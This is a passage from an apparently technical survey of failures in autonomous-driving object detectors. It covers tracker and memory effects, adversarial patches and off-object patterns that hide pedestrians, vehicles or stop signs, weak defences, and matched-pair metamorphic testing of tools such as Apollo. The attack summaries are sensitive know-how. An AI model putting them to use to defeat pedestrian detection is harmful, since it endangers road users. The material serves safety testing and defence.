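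The simpler attack did sometimes succeed early, in up to about 25% of cases, for a reason that also applies to accidental detection failures. While the detector misses a vehicle, the tracker can only extrapolate its path. If the car changes heading during the gap, the vehicle may reappear too far from its predicted position for the tracker to match the two. A gap caused by an ordinary parked van could have the same result if the car was turning at the time.

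Jia and colleagues selected the clips by hand, tested only one detector (YOLOv3) and changed only recorded video. The targets were vehicles, and the pattern was on the same vehicle that the tracker lost. The results show how a tracker can prolong a brief error, but they do not show that ordinary objects cause the kind of error a tracker would prolong.

Wu and colleagues ruined the output of four common trackers in a driving simulator by attacking only the detector. With YOLOv3, a tracking score that combines detection quality with consistency of identity fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. This is compatible with the previous result because their attack added noise to the whole image for 300 consecutive frames and mostly created false boxes rather than hiding real objects. In the worst case, the tracker made almost nine errors for every real object. A tracker can tolerate a short gap in one object's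 detections, but it copes much less well with many plausible-looking false boxes that continue frame after frame.

### Detectors that carry a memory

A detector with a learned memory uses earlier frames to determine which boxes to output, whereas a tracker works on the boxes after the detector has output them.

BEVFormer, a camera-based detector from 2022, combines the images from around the car into a bird's-eye-view map. This is a grid laid over the ground, seen from above, with a set of features in each cell. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Object-Centric Temporal Modeling for Efficient Multi-View 3D Object Detection*, describe how models of this type carry the map forward. The model first shifts the previous map to account for the car's own movement. If the car has driven 5 metres, a post that was 20 metres ahead is now 15 metres ahead. The model then computes

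*M*(*t*) = φ(*M*(*t* − 1), *F*(*t*)),

where *F*(*t*) is the map from the current images, *M*(*t* − 1) is the shifted map from the previous step, and φ is a learned way of merging the two. Since *M*(*t* − 1) already includes the map before it, and so on back, there is no fixed moment at which an earlier frame stops mattering.

The shift corrects for the car's movement but not for the movement of other road users. In nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the labelled frames are half a second apart. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that time, so the remembered features lie that far behind the cyclist's real position. If the woman is standing there, the model merges the cyclist's features with hers. Wang and colleagues note this misplacement and say such models need to draw on a wide area of the map to reduce it. They do not report whether it ever hides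 a pedestrian.

StreamPETR, a transformer detector, stores objects instead of a map. After each frame, it adds the 256 candidate objects with the highest scores to a queue, along with their features, positions and velocities. The queue holds four frames, and each new frame replaces the oldest. To process the current frame, StreamPETR uses 900 queries, 256 of which come directly from the previous frame. In the attention step, all 900 queries can draw on one another and on the 1,024 stored objects.

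That attention step also removes duplicates, as in other transformer detectors, so a stored entry for a departed cyclist could in principle lower the woman's score by making her query look like a duplicate. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test for it. The queue covers about two seconds at half-second intervals, but an object's influence can last longer because each stored entry was computed partly from earlier ones.

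A third design uses only a fixed number of recent images. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) studied a detector that takes in four images at once, spaced half a second apart, and keeps no information from earlier images. An object that left the view more than 1.5 seconds ago therefore cannot affect the detector's output.

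### Corrupted frames in the memory

A memory can spread an error or dampen it, depending on how much of the history is affected. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both cases in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, using images they had optimised to cause errors. They used the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and speed.

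When the current frame was corrupted, two detectors scored higher if they combined it with a clean, recent frame. BEVDepth scored 0.214 with the earlier frame and 0.149 without it, and BEVDet scored 0.159 with it and 0.107 without it.

In the BEVFormer tests, every frame was corrupted. The larger version of the model scored slightly lower with its memory (0.145) than without it (0.159), which suggests that the memory had accumulated errors. The smaller version scored higher with its memory (0.159) than without it (0.132), but without memory it was weak even on clean images. Both versions kept a smaller share of their clean score under attack when they used memory. The smaller version kept 33% with memory and 50% without it, while the larger version kept 28% with memory and 38% without it. These shares are rough because the clean scores come from a larger set of recordings than the attacked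 ones.

Xie and colleagues also measured how far the attack pushed BEVFormer's internal map from its normal state. Under continuous attack, the error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. When only the eleventh frame was corrupt, the error in that frame was 0.16, compared with 0.22 under continuous attack.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues added optimised noise to different combinations of their detector's four input frames. They found that the attack was strongest when it included the frames just before the current one and weakest when it changed only the oldest. It was also significantly weaker when it changed only the current frame. With noise in all four frames, average precision for cars fell from about 75% to 2%.

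A van that stays in view for several seconds appears in many consecutive frames, so it resembles continuous corruption more than a single bad frame. The resemblance is only in duration, because the noise in these experiments, unlike a van, was optimised to cause errors.

### Changing only the past

To isolate the effect of history, a researcher has to hold the current image fixed and change only the frames before it. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with BEVFormer in *AdvMTO*. They digitally placed a traffic cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car in nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours so that the detector would miss it. They then ran the detector on the same current image with two different histories of 17 to 22 frames. The cone had its normal colours in one history and the optimised colours, as in the current image, in the other.

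| Cone in the current image | Cone in the earlier images | Average confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.793 |
| Optimised | Normal | 0.239 |
| Optimised | Optimised | 0.103 |

The last two rows differ only in the cone's past appearance, yet the score fell by more than half. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the detector missed the cone in 129 of 181 placements when its past appearance was normal and in 155 when it was optimised. This is strong evidence that a detector's memory can determine whether it reports an object in an unchanged image.

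The cone result is weaker evidence about the woman and the van. The cone affected its own detection rather than another object's, and the optimised colours in the current image had already brought its score close to the threshold. The colours also had to be optimised. When Cui and colleagues recoloured the cone at random, with about the same amount of visible change, BEVFormer gave it an average score of 0.823, slightly higher than the normal cone's.

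Another of their tests used a normal cone, which makes it closer to ordinary driving. BEVFusion, a detector that uses cameras and LiDAR, combines the current LiDAR scan with nine earlier ones. The cone scored 0.443 when the researchers inserted it into all ten scans and 0.327, about a quarter less, when they inserted it only into the current one. Part of the drop may have occurred because the detector had fewer LiDAR points to work with. A pedestrian who has just stepped into view is also missing from the earlier scans, so those scans cannot support the detection.

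None of these experiments tested whether an ordinary object that appears only in earlier frames can make the detector miss a different road user. Such a failure is plausible, because AdvMTO shows that earlier frames can change a current detection, and the designs of BEVFormer and StreamPETR could let earlier information about one object affect the detection of another.

### What history recovers

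Developers give detectors information from earlier frames to help them find people they would miss in a single frame. A pedestrian who walks behind a lamp post is still there, and the last few frames are evidence of that. Psychologists use the term object permanence for the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Fürst, Bhugra and colleagues (2022), in *Object Permanence in Object Detection Leveraging Temporal Priors at Inference Time*, added a simple version of it to the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN by feeding the boxes from the previous frame back in as extra region proposals, without retraining the detector. In one scene, the modified detector kept finding a person whom a street light hid for 30 frames, while the original did not.

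The best version raised average precision from 53.8 to 64.1 points across 11 pedestrian videos, many of them crowded. A lighter version gained 7.3 points and added only 3 milliseconds to the 550 milliseconds needed to process each frame. Detectors with a learned memory gain as much or more. StreamPETR's average precision on nuScenes was 0.317 without stored frames, 0.394 with one and 0.402 with four, and its average error in estimating speed fell by almost two-thirds. The detector that Pavlitskaya and colleagues studied reached 52% on cars with two input frames, 63% with three and 73% with four.

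These gains make it hard to justify ignoring earlier frames altogether. A car that used only the current frame would avoid detection failures caused by earlier frames, but it would probably miss more pedestrians overall, especially partly hidden ones.

Using information from earlier frames sometimes made detection worse on ordinary video, with no attacker involved. On one of the 11 videos, the best version of the method lost 3.1 points, and the original detector with a standard Kalman filter added lost 13.3. In one crowded video, carrying 200 boxes forward raised average precision by 18.7 points, but carrying only 50 lowered it by 24.3. This was probably because 50 boxes were too few for the crowd, so boxes for some people displaced those for others.

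The lighter version did not lose points on any of the 11 videos. It adds the previous boxes to the list of proposals, and the second stage then scores each proposal on the current image. The second stage can therefore immediately reject an old box on road that is now empty. An old box near the woman does not replace the proposals that the detector makes for her from the current frame.

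## How these failures differ from adversarial attacks on a single object

An adversarial attack is a change to a scene or an image designed to make a learned system fail. The attacker usually optimises the change with a program that repeatedly adjusts a pattern and checks the detector's response until the detector makes the desired mistake.

In an on-object attack, the attacker changes the appearance of the object they want the detector to miss, for example by fixing a printed pattern to a pedestrian's coat. Tracker hijacking and the recoloured cone in AdvMTO were on-object attacks. In an off-object attack, the attacker changes something else, such as a poster on a wall across the road, and leaves the pedestrian alone. An accidental failure involves no attacker, as when the delivery van is at the left-hand kerb because its driver has a parcel to deliver.

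| | On-object attack | Off-object attack | Accidental failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change lies | On the road user that the detector misses | Elsewhere in the scene | Elsewhere in the scene |
| Optimised to cause the error? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does someone intend it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How often it occurs in normal traffic | Depends on how many people try it; the experiments below do not measure this | Same as for on-object attacks | Ordinary objects are always present, but the share that cause a miss is unknown |
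| Defences that fit | Finding or removing the pattern on the victim; training on patched examples | Limiting the influence of distant pixels; searching the whole scene for patterns | Limiting the influence of distant pixels; testing ordinary objects in matched pairs |

In off-object attacks, as in accidental failures, the change is outside the object, but an attacker makes it deliberately, as in on-object attacks. Off-object attacks are therefore useful evidence about accidental failures, but it is easy to read too much into them.

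### Printed patches on pedestrians

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, printed an optimised pattern on a sheet of A4 paper and fixed it to the chest of a person standing in a road. A phone inside a car filmed the approach at about 7 km/h, from 20 metres away until the car reached the person. When the person held blank paper, YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, found them with a confidence above 0.9. With the pattern, it missed them over roughly the last 4 metres, for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.30 seconds. Patches from three earlier methods hid the person for 0.40 seconds at most.

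That duration is largely due to the low speed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds, and it would already be braking if it had detected the person from further away. The experiment shows that a sheet of paper can hide someone from a detector at close range, but it does not show that a car in normal traffic would hit them.

Cao and colleagues also ran much larger tests on recorded images, with a stricter measure of success than most attack studies use. They counted an image as a success only if at least one person had no box touching them. Average precision is a looser measure because it falls even if a detector draws several badly fitting boxes on a person, and a car would probably still brake for those. When the attacker could not inspect the target detector and had to optimise the patch on a different one, the patches succeeded on average in over 54% of images from seven driving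 datasets.

In their control condition, an unoptimised patch of random noise made at least one person go undetected in 16% to 23% of images, depending on the detector. An optimised patch did so in 31% to 71%. The test included only people whom the detector had found without a patch, so the random patch caused those misses, presumably by hiding part of each person. Some of the harm from a patch placed on an object therefore comes from ordinary partial occlusion.

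*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger effects. On an established set of pedestrian photographs, patches optimised for each of eight detectors cut average precision to between 0.9% and 28.4%, where 100% stands for the detector's output without a patch. Following Cao and colleagues' reasoning, some of that drop may come from poor boxes around people the detector still found. Yan and colleagues also had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square, but they measured its success at 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, which suits a surveillance camera in a corridor better than a moving car.

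### Patterns placed away from the victim

*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest early demonstration of an off-object attack. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and tries to stop it from detecting one chosen class, such as people. The attacker may change only a square in the top left corner of the image, covering less than 6% of its area. The researchers tested YOLOv2, an older one-stage detector, only on images in which the square did not overlap any object of the chosen class. They also ignored false boxes on the square itself so that the score would reflect the attack's effect on the detection of real objects.

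| What was in the corner | Average precision, mean of 20 classes | Average precision, people |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 76.0 | 75.6 |
| White square | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| Random noise | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| Ordinary object cut from elsewhere | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| Optimised pattern | 55.4 | 59.9 |

Each of these patterns was specific to one image. A single pattern per class, tested on new images, reduced detection performance about as much on average, although the drop for people was smaller, from 75.4 to 65.2. On street images from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a single pattern lowered average precision from 51.7 to 34.2 for people and from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars. The detector was trained on everyday photographs rather than street scenes, so its performance on these images was below its best even without the attack.

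Saha and colleagues also tested whether the damage depended on the wide receptive field. They retrained the detector with its later layers restricted to 1×1 windows, which stops those layers from mixing in neighbouring positions. Average precision was then 59.55 without the corner pattern and 59.57 with it, so the pattern no longer had an effect. The restriction also made the detector much worse on clean images, but the result is good evidence that the pattern had worked by reaching the features of distant objects.

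In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) looked for much fainter changes. They added noise only to the right half of KITTI images and measured how detections on the left changed. To find the noise, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, and searched for noise that was faint, far from any detected object, and as damaging as possible. They trained 25 copies of YOLOv5 and 25 of DETR, an early transformer detector, from different random starting points and tested 16 images on each.

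Doan and colleagues scored the damage much as Rosenfeld and colleagues had, by averaging each original box's best overlap with a new box of the same class, so a score of 1 means that no original box changed. Their search found faint, distant noise that lowered the score to about 0.6. In an image with five boxes, that could mean that two objects disappeared and the other three boxes stayed in place, or that all five boxes survived but shifted. They observed both, along with "ghost" objects and objects that the detector found only when the noise was present. In one example, noise in one half of the picture made YOLOv5 miss bicycles in the other half. They do not report how often objects disappeared.

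DETR's detections degraded more than YOLOv5's, and with less noise. In one street scene, YOLOv5's detections on the left looked the same even when the noise on the right was plainly visible, while much fainter noise shrank DETR's box around a car. Doan and colleagues suggest that DETR's attention between distant regions is responsible, but the two detectors differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show that attention is the cause. The researchers also found that the attack works against a group of detectors whose outputs are considered together, so running several similar detectors may not provide much protection.

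Both of these attacks changed pixels in a recorded image. An attacker on a real street has to place an object where a camera will see it from changing distances and angles. In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the attacker puts a printed pattern just below a stop sign without covering the sign. With the best patterns, YOLOv3 missed the sign in 66.6% of 500 test photographs and YOLOv5 in 58.6%, including any misses that would have occurred without the pattern. In a driving simulator, the detector found the sign throughout a nine-second approach without the pattern, but missed it 59% of the time with it.

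Lin and colleagues also tested a printed version of the pattern outdoors. It worked most reliably at close range and from straight ahead, and stopped working at about 50 degrees to either side. A stop sign is flat and has a fixed appearance, so the results may not carry over to pedestrians. The pattern was also right next to the sign, where a detector's features mix most strongly.

In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to solid objects and to bird's-eye-view detectors such as BEVFormer. They inserted computer-generated cylinders, 2 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, into nuScenes driving images. Each cylinder stood 10 centimetres from a rear corner of a vehicle without touching it. A plain grey cylinder served as the control. In the main experiment, the attacker had full access to the detector.

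| Detector | Average precision, no cylinders | Average precision, grey cylinders | Average precision, optimised cylinders | Drop in vehicles detected, grey to optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 | 45.4% |
| BEVDet4D | 0.314 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 43.8% |
| BEVFormer | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.210 | 24.5% |

These results are from tests with realistic occlusion, in which nearer vehicles hide the cylinders behind them. The tests used 15 cylinders at a time, far more than an attacker would probably place on one street. A single optimised cylinder at a random visible spot 7 to 27 metres from the car reduced the number of vehicles BEVDet detected by 17.5%, and ten cylinders reduced it by 79.3%.

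Moving the cylinder away from the vehicle weakened the attack only slowly. A cylinder optimised for a distance of half a metre reduced detections by 44.4% at that distance and by 40.4% at 3 metres. Li and colleagues also printed an optimised surface and photographed it beside real vehicles, moving one camera between six positions to imitate a car's camera ring. In one example, the object was visible only in the right-hand view, but the predictions in the left-hand view also changed. The physical tests produced only a handful of examples and no success rate, and in many of the examples the vehicle's bounding box shifted rather than disappeared.

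### Whether attacks and accidents are separate problems

An attack and an accident ask different things of the same detector. Let *s* be the woman's confidence score without the van, *t* the confidence threshold, and *d*(*v*) the amount by which adding object *v* lowers her score. In this simplified picture, the detector misses her if

*d*(*v*) > *s* − *t*.

An attacker searches for one object or pattern that makes *d*(*v*) as large as possible. The accident rate is the probability that this inequality holds for a pedestrian and an object that a car meets in ordinary traffic. A successful search provides almost no information about that probability. Saha and colleagues used a square of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value. This allows 256 to the power of 30,000 possible patterns, and the search showed that at least one of them works.

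The formula also suggests that the two problems affect different pedestrians. Optimised patterns may be able to make the detector miss someone who scores far above the threshold, but ordinary objects are more likely to affect the detection of people it only just recognises, such as those who are distant or partly hidden.

The control conditions support treating the problems separately. In the corner experiment, the optimised pattern lowered average precision by about 20 points, while a white square, random noise and an ordinary object left it almost unchanged. In AdvMTO, randomly recolouring the cone did not make it harder to detect. If ordinary objects often had effects like those of optimised patterns, these controls should have reduced detection too.

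These results don't rule out a rarer effect. Saha and colleagues computed average precision with a confidence threshold of just 0.005, so if an ordinary object pushed a woman's score below a car's threshold of 0.5, she could still count as detected in that calculation. Average precision can also stay the same if an object makes the detector lose some people and find others, and Doan and colleagues saw changes in both directions. The control object was also always in the same corner, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues moved ordinary objects all over their pictures and found positions where detections elsewhere changed.

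The grey cylinder lowered BEVDet's average precision from 0.309 to 0.275. Li and colleagues attribute this to occlusion, since a cylinder next to a vehicle often hides part of the vehicle. Occlusion probably explains most of the drop, but some of it could be an accidental context effect. Li and colleagues did not report results separately for vehicles that remained fully visible, so the published figures cannot be used to measure that effect.

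The optimised surfaces also suggest that attacks and accidents may overlap. Nearly all of the attack's effect came from the cylinder's colours, and changing only its shape had little effect. The surface optimised against BEVFormer resembled pedestrians, and a cube optimised against BEVDet had markings like traffic cones and people. Li and colleagues think the detectors may have learned misleading associations from their training data. If so, real people and cones next to a vehicle might also affect its detection. This conjecture is based on how a few patterns look, but a tester could check it with ordinary cones.

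The two problems share a pathway but differ in frequency and cause. An attack needs someone with a motive, usually some knowledge of the detector, and a suitable place for the pattern. Accidental failures need none of this, and even a very low rate could matter across a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that each car passes 200 pedestrians an hour and that an unrelated object makes the detector miss one in 100,000 of them. A single car would have such a miss about once every 500 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would have about two an hour. The true rate could be higher or far lower.

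A proof that no pattern in a given region of the image can change a detection also shows that no ordinary object in that region can change it. Certified defences aim for such proofs, although a nearby van may fill more of the image than the proof covers. Attack experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary failures. A successful attack does not show that ordinary objects cause failures, and failing to find one does not show that the detector is safe, because a better search might succeed.

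### Why defences against attacks may not help

One common defence is adversarial training. Developers make small, strictly limited pixel changes to copies of their training images so that the detector makes errors, then train it to give the right answer anyway. Li and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and replaced 10% of BEVDet's training data with such images.

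A parked van changes only the pixels it covers, but it can change them by a large amount. If the road surface has a pixel value of 90 and a white van has a value of 230, each covered pixel changes by 140. Training on changes of up to 8 per pixel therefore includes nothing like the van, and there is no strong reason to expect it to help the detector handle the van. Saha and colleagues make a similar point about patches, which can also change a few pixels by any amount.

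Li and colleagues tested the hardened BEVDet with cylinders optimised against the original version. The cylinders reduced the number of detected vehicles by 34.6%, compared with 45.4% before, so the training helped only somewhat, even though the attacker had not adapted to it. The grey cylinder is the more relevant comparison for accidents, and it lowered average precision by about 11% in both detectors. If some of that loss came from context, the training did not visibly reduce it. The hardened detector also did slightly worse on unaltered scenes, with an average precision of 0.284 instead of 0.309.

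Training on the patches themselves addresses the problem more directly, but it takes a lot of computation because the developer has to optimise a new pattern again and again. Saha and colleagues spent almost six days on one version. In a version that needed less computation, the optimised corner pattern still lowered average precision from 70.5 to 50.5, about the same drop as in the undefended detector. Even if such training worked, it would teach the detector to ignore strange-looking patterns, so it would not address failures caused by ordinary objects such as a van.

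Other defences search for the patch. Cao and colleagues tested two of them against their own pattern. The first blacks out any area it identifies as a patch. With this defence, the share of images in which the detector completely missed a person rose from 38.4% to 50.7% on KITTI and fell only from 54.4% to 48.0% on another driving dataset. The defence often overlooked small patches and sometimes blacked out buildings behind the pedestrian. The second uses its own detector to locate patches. That detector's average precision was 99.5% on the kind of low-resolution photographs it was trained on, but only 43% to 58% on driving images.

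An attacker can also adapt to such a search. Saha and colleagues trained a network to recognise images containing their corner pattern, and it flagged 98.3% of them. They then optimised new patterns to fool both this network and the detector. The network flagged 5.5% of the images with the new patterns, which impaired detection almost as much as the original ones.

Even a perfect patch finder would not help against an accidental failure, because there is no patch to find. The woman is wearing an ordinary coat, so inspecting her would reveal nothing suspicious. Searching the whole scene would turn up a delivery van, which is a normal thing to see on a street. If the software blacked out the van, the detector might find the woman again, but the planner would no longer account for the van, which is a real obstacle.

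Some defences use context to detect attacks. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes a method that looks for predictions that conflict with their surroundings, such as a region of an object that suggests a different class from the regions next to it. The method generally works better when a scene contains more objects, because there are more relationships to check. It suits attacks that make the detector label a pedestrian as something implausible for the scene. It is unlikely to flag an error when the detector misses the woman, because a parked van beside an empty stretch of kerb is a common sight.

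## Testing for the failure with matched pairs

To test for a context-induced failure, a tester runs the detector on a matched pair of inputs, the same street with and without the van, and compares the two lists of objects. This is a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they have no correct output to check a program against. For example, a programmer may not know the sine of 37 degrees but knows it must equal the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

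The oracle problem is the lack of a known correct output to check a system against. For a detector, the correct output would be a box around every road user in every frame, and people have to draw those boxes by hand. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes this problem as still a major bottleneck in testing self-driving software.

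### What must stay the same

With the van in the scene, the detector must still find every object that it found without the van. If *O* is the set of objects it reports for the original scene and *O*′ the set for the edited one, the relation is

*O* ⊆ *O*′.

The second set may be larger, since it should also contain the van. The violation rate is the share of matched pairs that break the relation.

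A pair can satisfy this relation even when the detector is failing badly. If it misses the woman both with and without the van, nothing disappears from the list and the pair passes. A pair can also break the relation when the output has improved, for example if the detector mistakes a litter bin for a pedestrian and adding the van makes the false pedestrian disappear. Labels on the original scenes solve this second problem by letting the tester count only the losses of real road users. Driving datasets such as KITTI come with hand-drawn boxes, which stay valid after the edit because the woman hasn't moved.

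### Choosing scenes and placing the object

The tester first picks source scenes and then something to add to them. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang, 2019) automated both steps in a tool called MetaOD. The tool cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs and discarded the smallest 90% in each class, because small cut-outs were often blurred or incomplete. The backgrounds were 500 photographs from the same collection. For each class of object already in a background, MetaOD picked the cut-out that looked most like the objects of that class in the picture and scaled it to their average size, so a photograph of three birds would get a fourth.

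This makes the pictures more plausible, but it also prevents MetaOD from adding a van to a street that has pedestrians but no van. To test that combination, the tester has to choose the object deliberately.

The new object must not cover anything the detector found in the original. Within that limit, its position greatly affects the number of errors. In a trial on 50 photographs, Wang inserted a bird at random places and then close to an existing object. Across eight detectors, random placement produced 1,454 errors and close placement produced 2,529. This fits what researchers know about receptive fields, in which nearby pixels have the most influence.

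Close placement is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how common they are. To estimate the failure rate in a particular city, a tester has to sample scenes, objects and positions roughly as often as a car would meet them there.

### Rendering the object

A van added to a street scene has to stand on the road, face a sensible direction and look smaller the further away it is. If the car also has LiDAR, the van has to appear at the same place in the LiDAR data. *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiTest, a tool that adds objects in this way to test detectors combining a camera with LiDAR.

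MultiTest starts with a KITTI scene and a 3D car model from its library of 1,674. A separate network identifies the LiDAR points on the road, and MultiTest chooses positions and headings on that surface. It rejects a position if the new car's 3D box would contain any existing object. To produce the LiDAR data, it simulates laser beams from the sensor's position and records where each beam first hits the model. It then drops a few points and adds a little noise, as a real sensor would. For the camera, it renders the same model from the same position and adjusts the colours to suit the photograph. Finally, it removes the points and pixels that the new car would hide.

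Gao and colleagues measured how well the camera and LiDAR data for the inserted car matched by projecting its LiDAR box onto the image and scoring the overlap with its image box. MultiTest averaged 0.82. Combining MetaOD with a separate LiDAR tool averaged 0.01, so the two boxes barely overlapped, as if they belonged to different cars. A detector that fails on such data may be failing because the sensor data are inconsistent, which rarely happens on a real road.

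### Matching the outputs and sorting the failures

The tester runs the same software with the same settings on both versions, then looks for each original box in the new output. Each new box can be matched to only one original box. Otherwise, a single box in a crowd could be matched to two people, and the tester would miss that one of them was no longer detected.

The result depends on how far a box may move before it counts as lost. Wang's MetaOD requires an overlap score of at least 0.5. MultiTest, by Gao and colleagues, records an object as missing only if no predicted box touches it, and classes smaller errors as location errors. If the woman's box shifted by half its width, giving an overlap score of 0.33, MetaOD would count her as lost, while MultiTest would record a location error. Violation rates from the two tools are therefore not comparable, even for the same detector.

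Some of the violations will be artefacts. The tester can rule out many of them by rerunning the pair to see whether the loss repeats, and by checking that the lost object was real and that neither the van nor its shadow overlaps it. Wang reran the detectors on about 800 failing images and inspected the results by hand. In every image, the detector had missed an existing object or reported one that was not there, rather than just mislabelling an object or fitting its box badly.

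### How often MetaOD and MultiTest broke the detectors

Wang tested four commercial services (from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft) and four public detectors. MetaOD produced 292,206 edited images, of which 38,345 (13.1%) led to errors. The error rate ranged from 10.5% for one version of Faster R-CNN to 15.6% for Amazon's service.

That total includes 9,386 images that MetaOD made by moving the object after finding a failure. It moved the object towards the middle of the group of existing objects and kept only the positions that still caused errors, so all of these images were failures. Without them, 28,959 of 282,820 images failed (10.2%). Since MetaOD placed the objects close to existing ones, the rate for objects further away is probably lower.

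Both percentages count an image as a failure if the detection results for any object in it change enough, whether the detector loses an object or reports a false new one, so neither is a miss rate for pedestrians. The detectors found between 2.6 and 14.7 objects per photograph on average. Most of the photographs were not street scenes, but in one driving image, which Wang chose partly because it was easy to read, the detector lost a cyclist and several cars after MetaOD added a vehicle.

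MultiTest searched more systematically. It added up to three cars to each scene, with up to five attempts per car, and kept a car only if it raised a score for how badly the detector was doing. Missed objects contributed half of that score, and nearer ones counted for more. If the LiDAR's range is 100 metres, a missed car 20 metres away adds 0.8 before weighting, and one 80 metres away adds 0.2.

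| MultiTest on 200 KITTI scenes | Missed objects, 3D detection | Missed objects, 2D detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cars at random valid positions | 72 | 56 |
| Cars at positions chosen by the search | 108 | 80 |

These are averages over the detectors tested for each task. The counts can't be treated as context-induced failures, for two reasons. An inserted car could hide up to 90% of an existing car before MultiTest excluded the hidden car from the results, so ordinary occlusion probably caused many of the misses. The relation also required the detector to find the inserted car, so missing that car counted as an error. Gao and colleagues inserted only cars and scored only the detection of cars, so their results don't cover pedestrians.

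Both tools' developers also retrained detectors on the failing images, which requires keeping some test data separate. Gao and colleagues trained on a fifth of their generated scenes and tested on the rest, where average precision rose from 69 to 86. MultiTest generated both sets, so the improvement on real streets could be smaller.

### Random points and Baidu's Apollo

The best-known matched-pair test of real driving software used extra LiDAR points rather than inserted objects. In 2018, Zhou and Sun tested the LiDAR part of Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo uses a detailed map to mark the drivable area, which consists of road surfaces and junctions, and discards LiDAR points outside it before looking for obstacles. Extra points outside that area should therefore make no difference. In Zhou and Sun's example, an insect 100 metres from the road should not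 affect whether the car detects a pedestrian in front of it.

They took frames from a recording Baidu's engineers made one morning in September 2017. For each test, they drew 1,000 frames at random and added 10, 100 or 1,000 points to each frame, outside the drivable area and with random height and brightness. A typical frame already had more than 100,000 points. They then compared the number of obstacles Apollo found before and after the points were added.

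| Extra points per frame | Frames with fewer obstacles than before | Violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 | 12.1% | 10.2% to 14.3% |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 | 33.5% | 30.6% to 36.5% |

In one frame, a pedestrian on the road disappeared from the output after Zhou and Sun added only 10 points. In another, three cars disappeared after they added 1,000. Apollo failed to detect some obstacles of every type it distinguishes, most often cars. Zhou and Sun reported the problem to Baidu, whose team confirmed that it could happen and suggested training on more varied data.

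Because Zhou and Sun compared only the totals, a frame passed if Apollo lost a pedestrian and gained a false obstacle elsewhere. The share of frames that broke the relation could therefore be higher than the table shows. But some of the lost obstacles may not have been real. The test also left out Apollo's tracker, which could have compensated for a loss lasting one frame, so the rates describe single frames, not how often a car would lose track of someone.

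This is still stronger evidence about accidents than any of the attack experiments, because nobody optimised the points. But the random points are a poor imitation of a real object. Real dust and insects do not scatter evenly through space, and some of the points would have been behind walls, where a laser cannot reach. A parked van produces a dense cluster of points in one place, and the test did not measure how that would affect Apollo.

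### Testing Apollo again

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested version 5.5 of Apollo's detector and four research models in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*. To find out how much a LiDAR's normal inaccuracy matters, they made changes smaller than a sensor's own errors to 3,769 KITTI frames. The table shows how much the number of detected obstacles changed. In the first two columns, the shifts were at most 2 centimetres and followed a bell curve.

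| Detector | All points in the scene shifted | Only points on the obstacles shifted | One or two points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 6.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| PointRCNN | 13.9% | 10.8% | 0.1% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 6.4% | 4.5% | 0% |
| TED | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Apollo was the only one that changed noticeably after losing a point or two. Pham and colleagues traced this to how Apollo filters its results. It adds up the confidence of all the points in a candidate region and discards the region if the total is too low, so removing one point can make it miss an obstacle whose total was just above the limit.

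The first two columns are more relevant to context. In all five detectors, shifting the surroundings along with the obstacles changed more detections than shifting the obstacles alone. Pham and colleagues think that points outside an obstacle's box probably affect whether the detector finds it. Their test didn't isolate that effect, because no version shifted only the surroundings. Such a version would be easy to run, and it would resemble the case of the woman and the van more closely than anything in the table.

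The matching rule may have increased the number of failures recorded for cars. A car counted as detected only if its predicted box had an overlap score of at least 0.7 with the true box, and the average score before any change was only 0.7 to 0.8. Many cars must have been close to the limit, so a small movement of the predicted box could turn a detected car into an undetected one.

### How precise a violation rate is

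The 27 violations in Zhou and Sun's smallest test are a sample, and another 1,000 frames would have given a slightly different number. To find the range of true rates that fit the result, a tester can look for every rate *p* that satisfies

|0.027 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 1,000).

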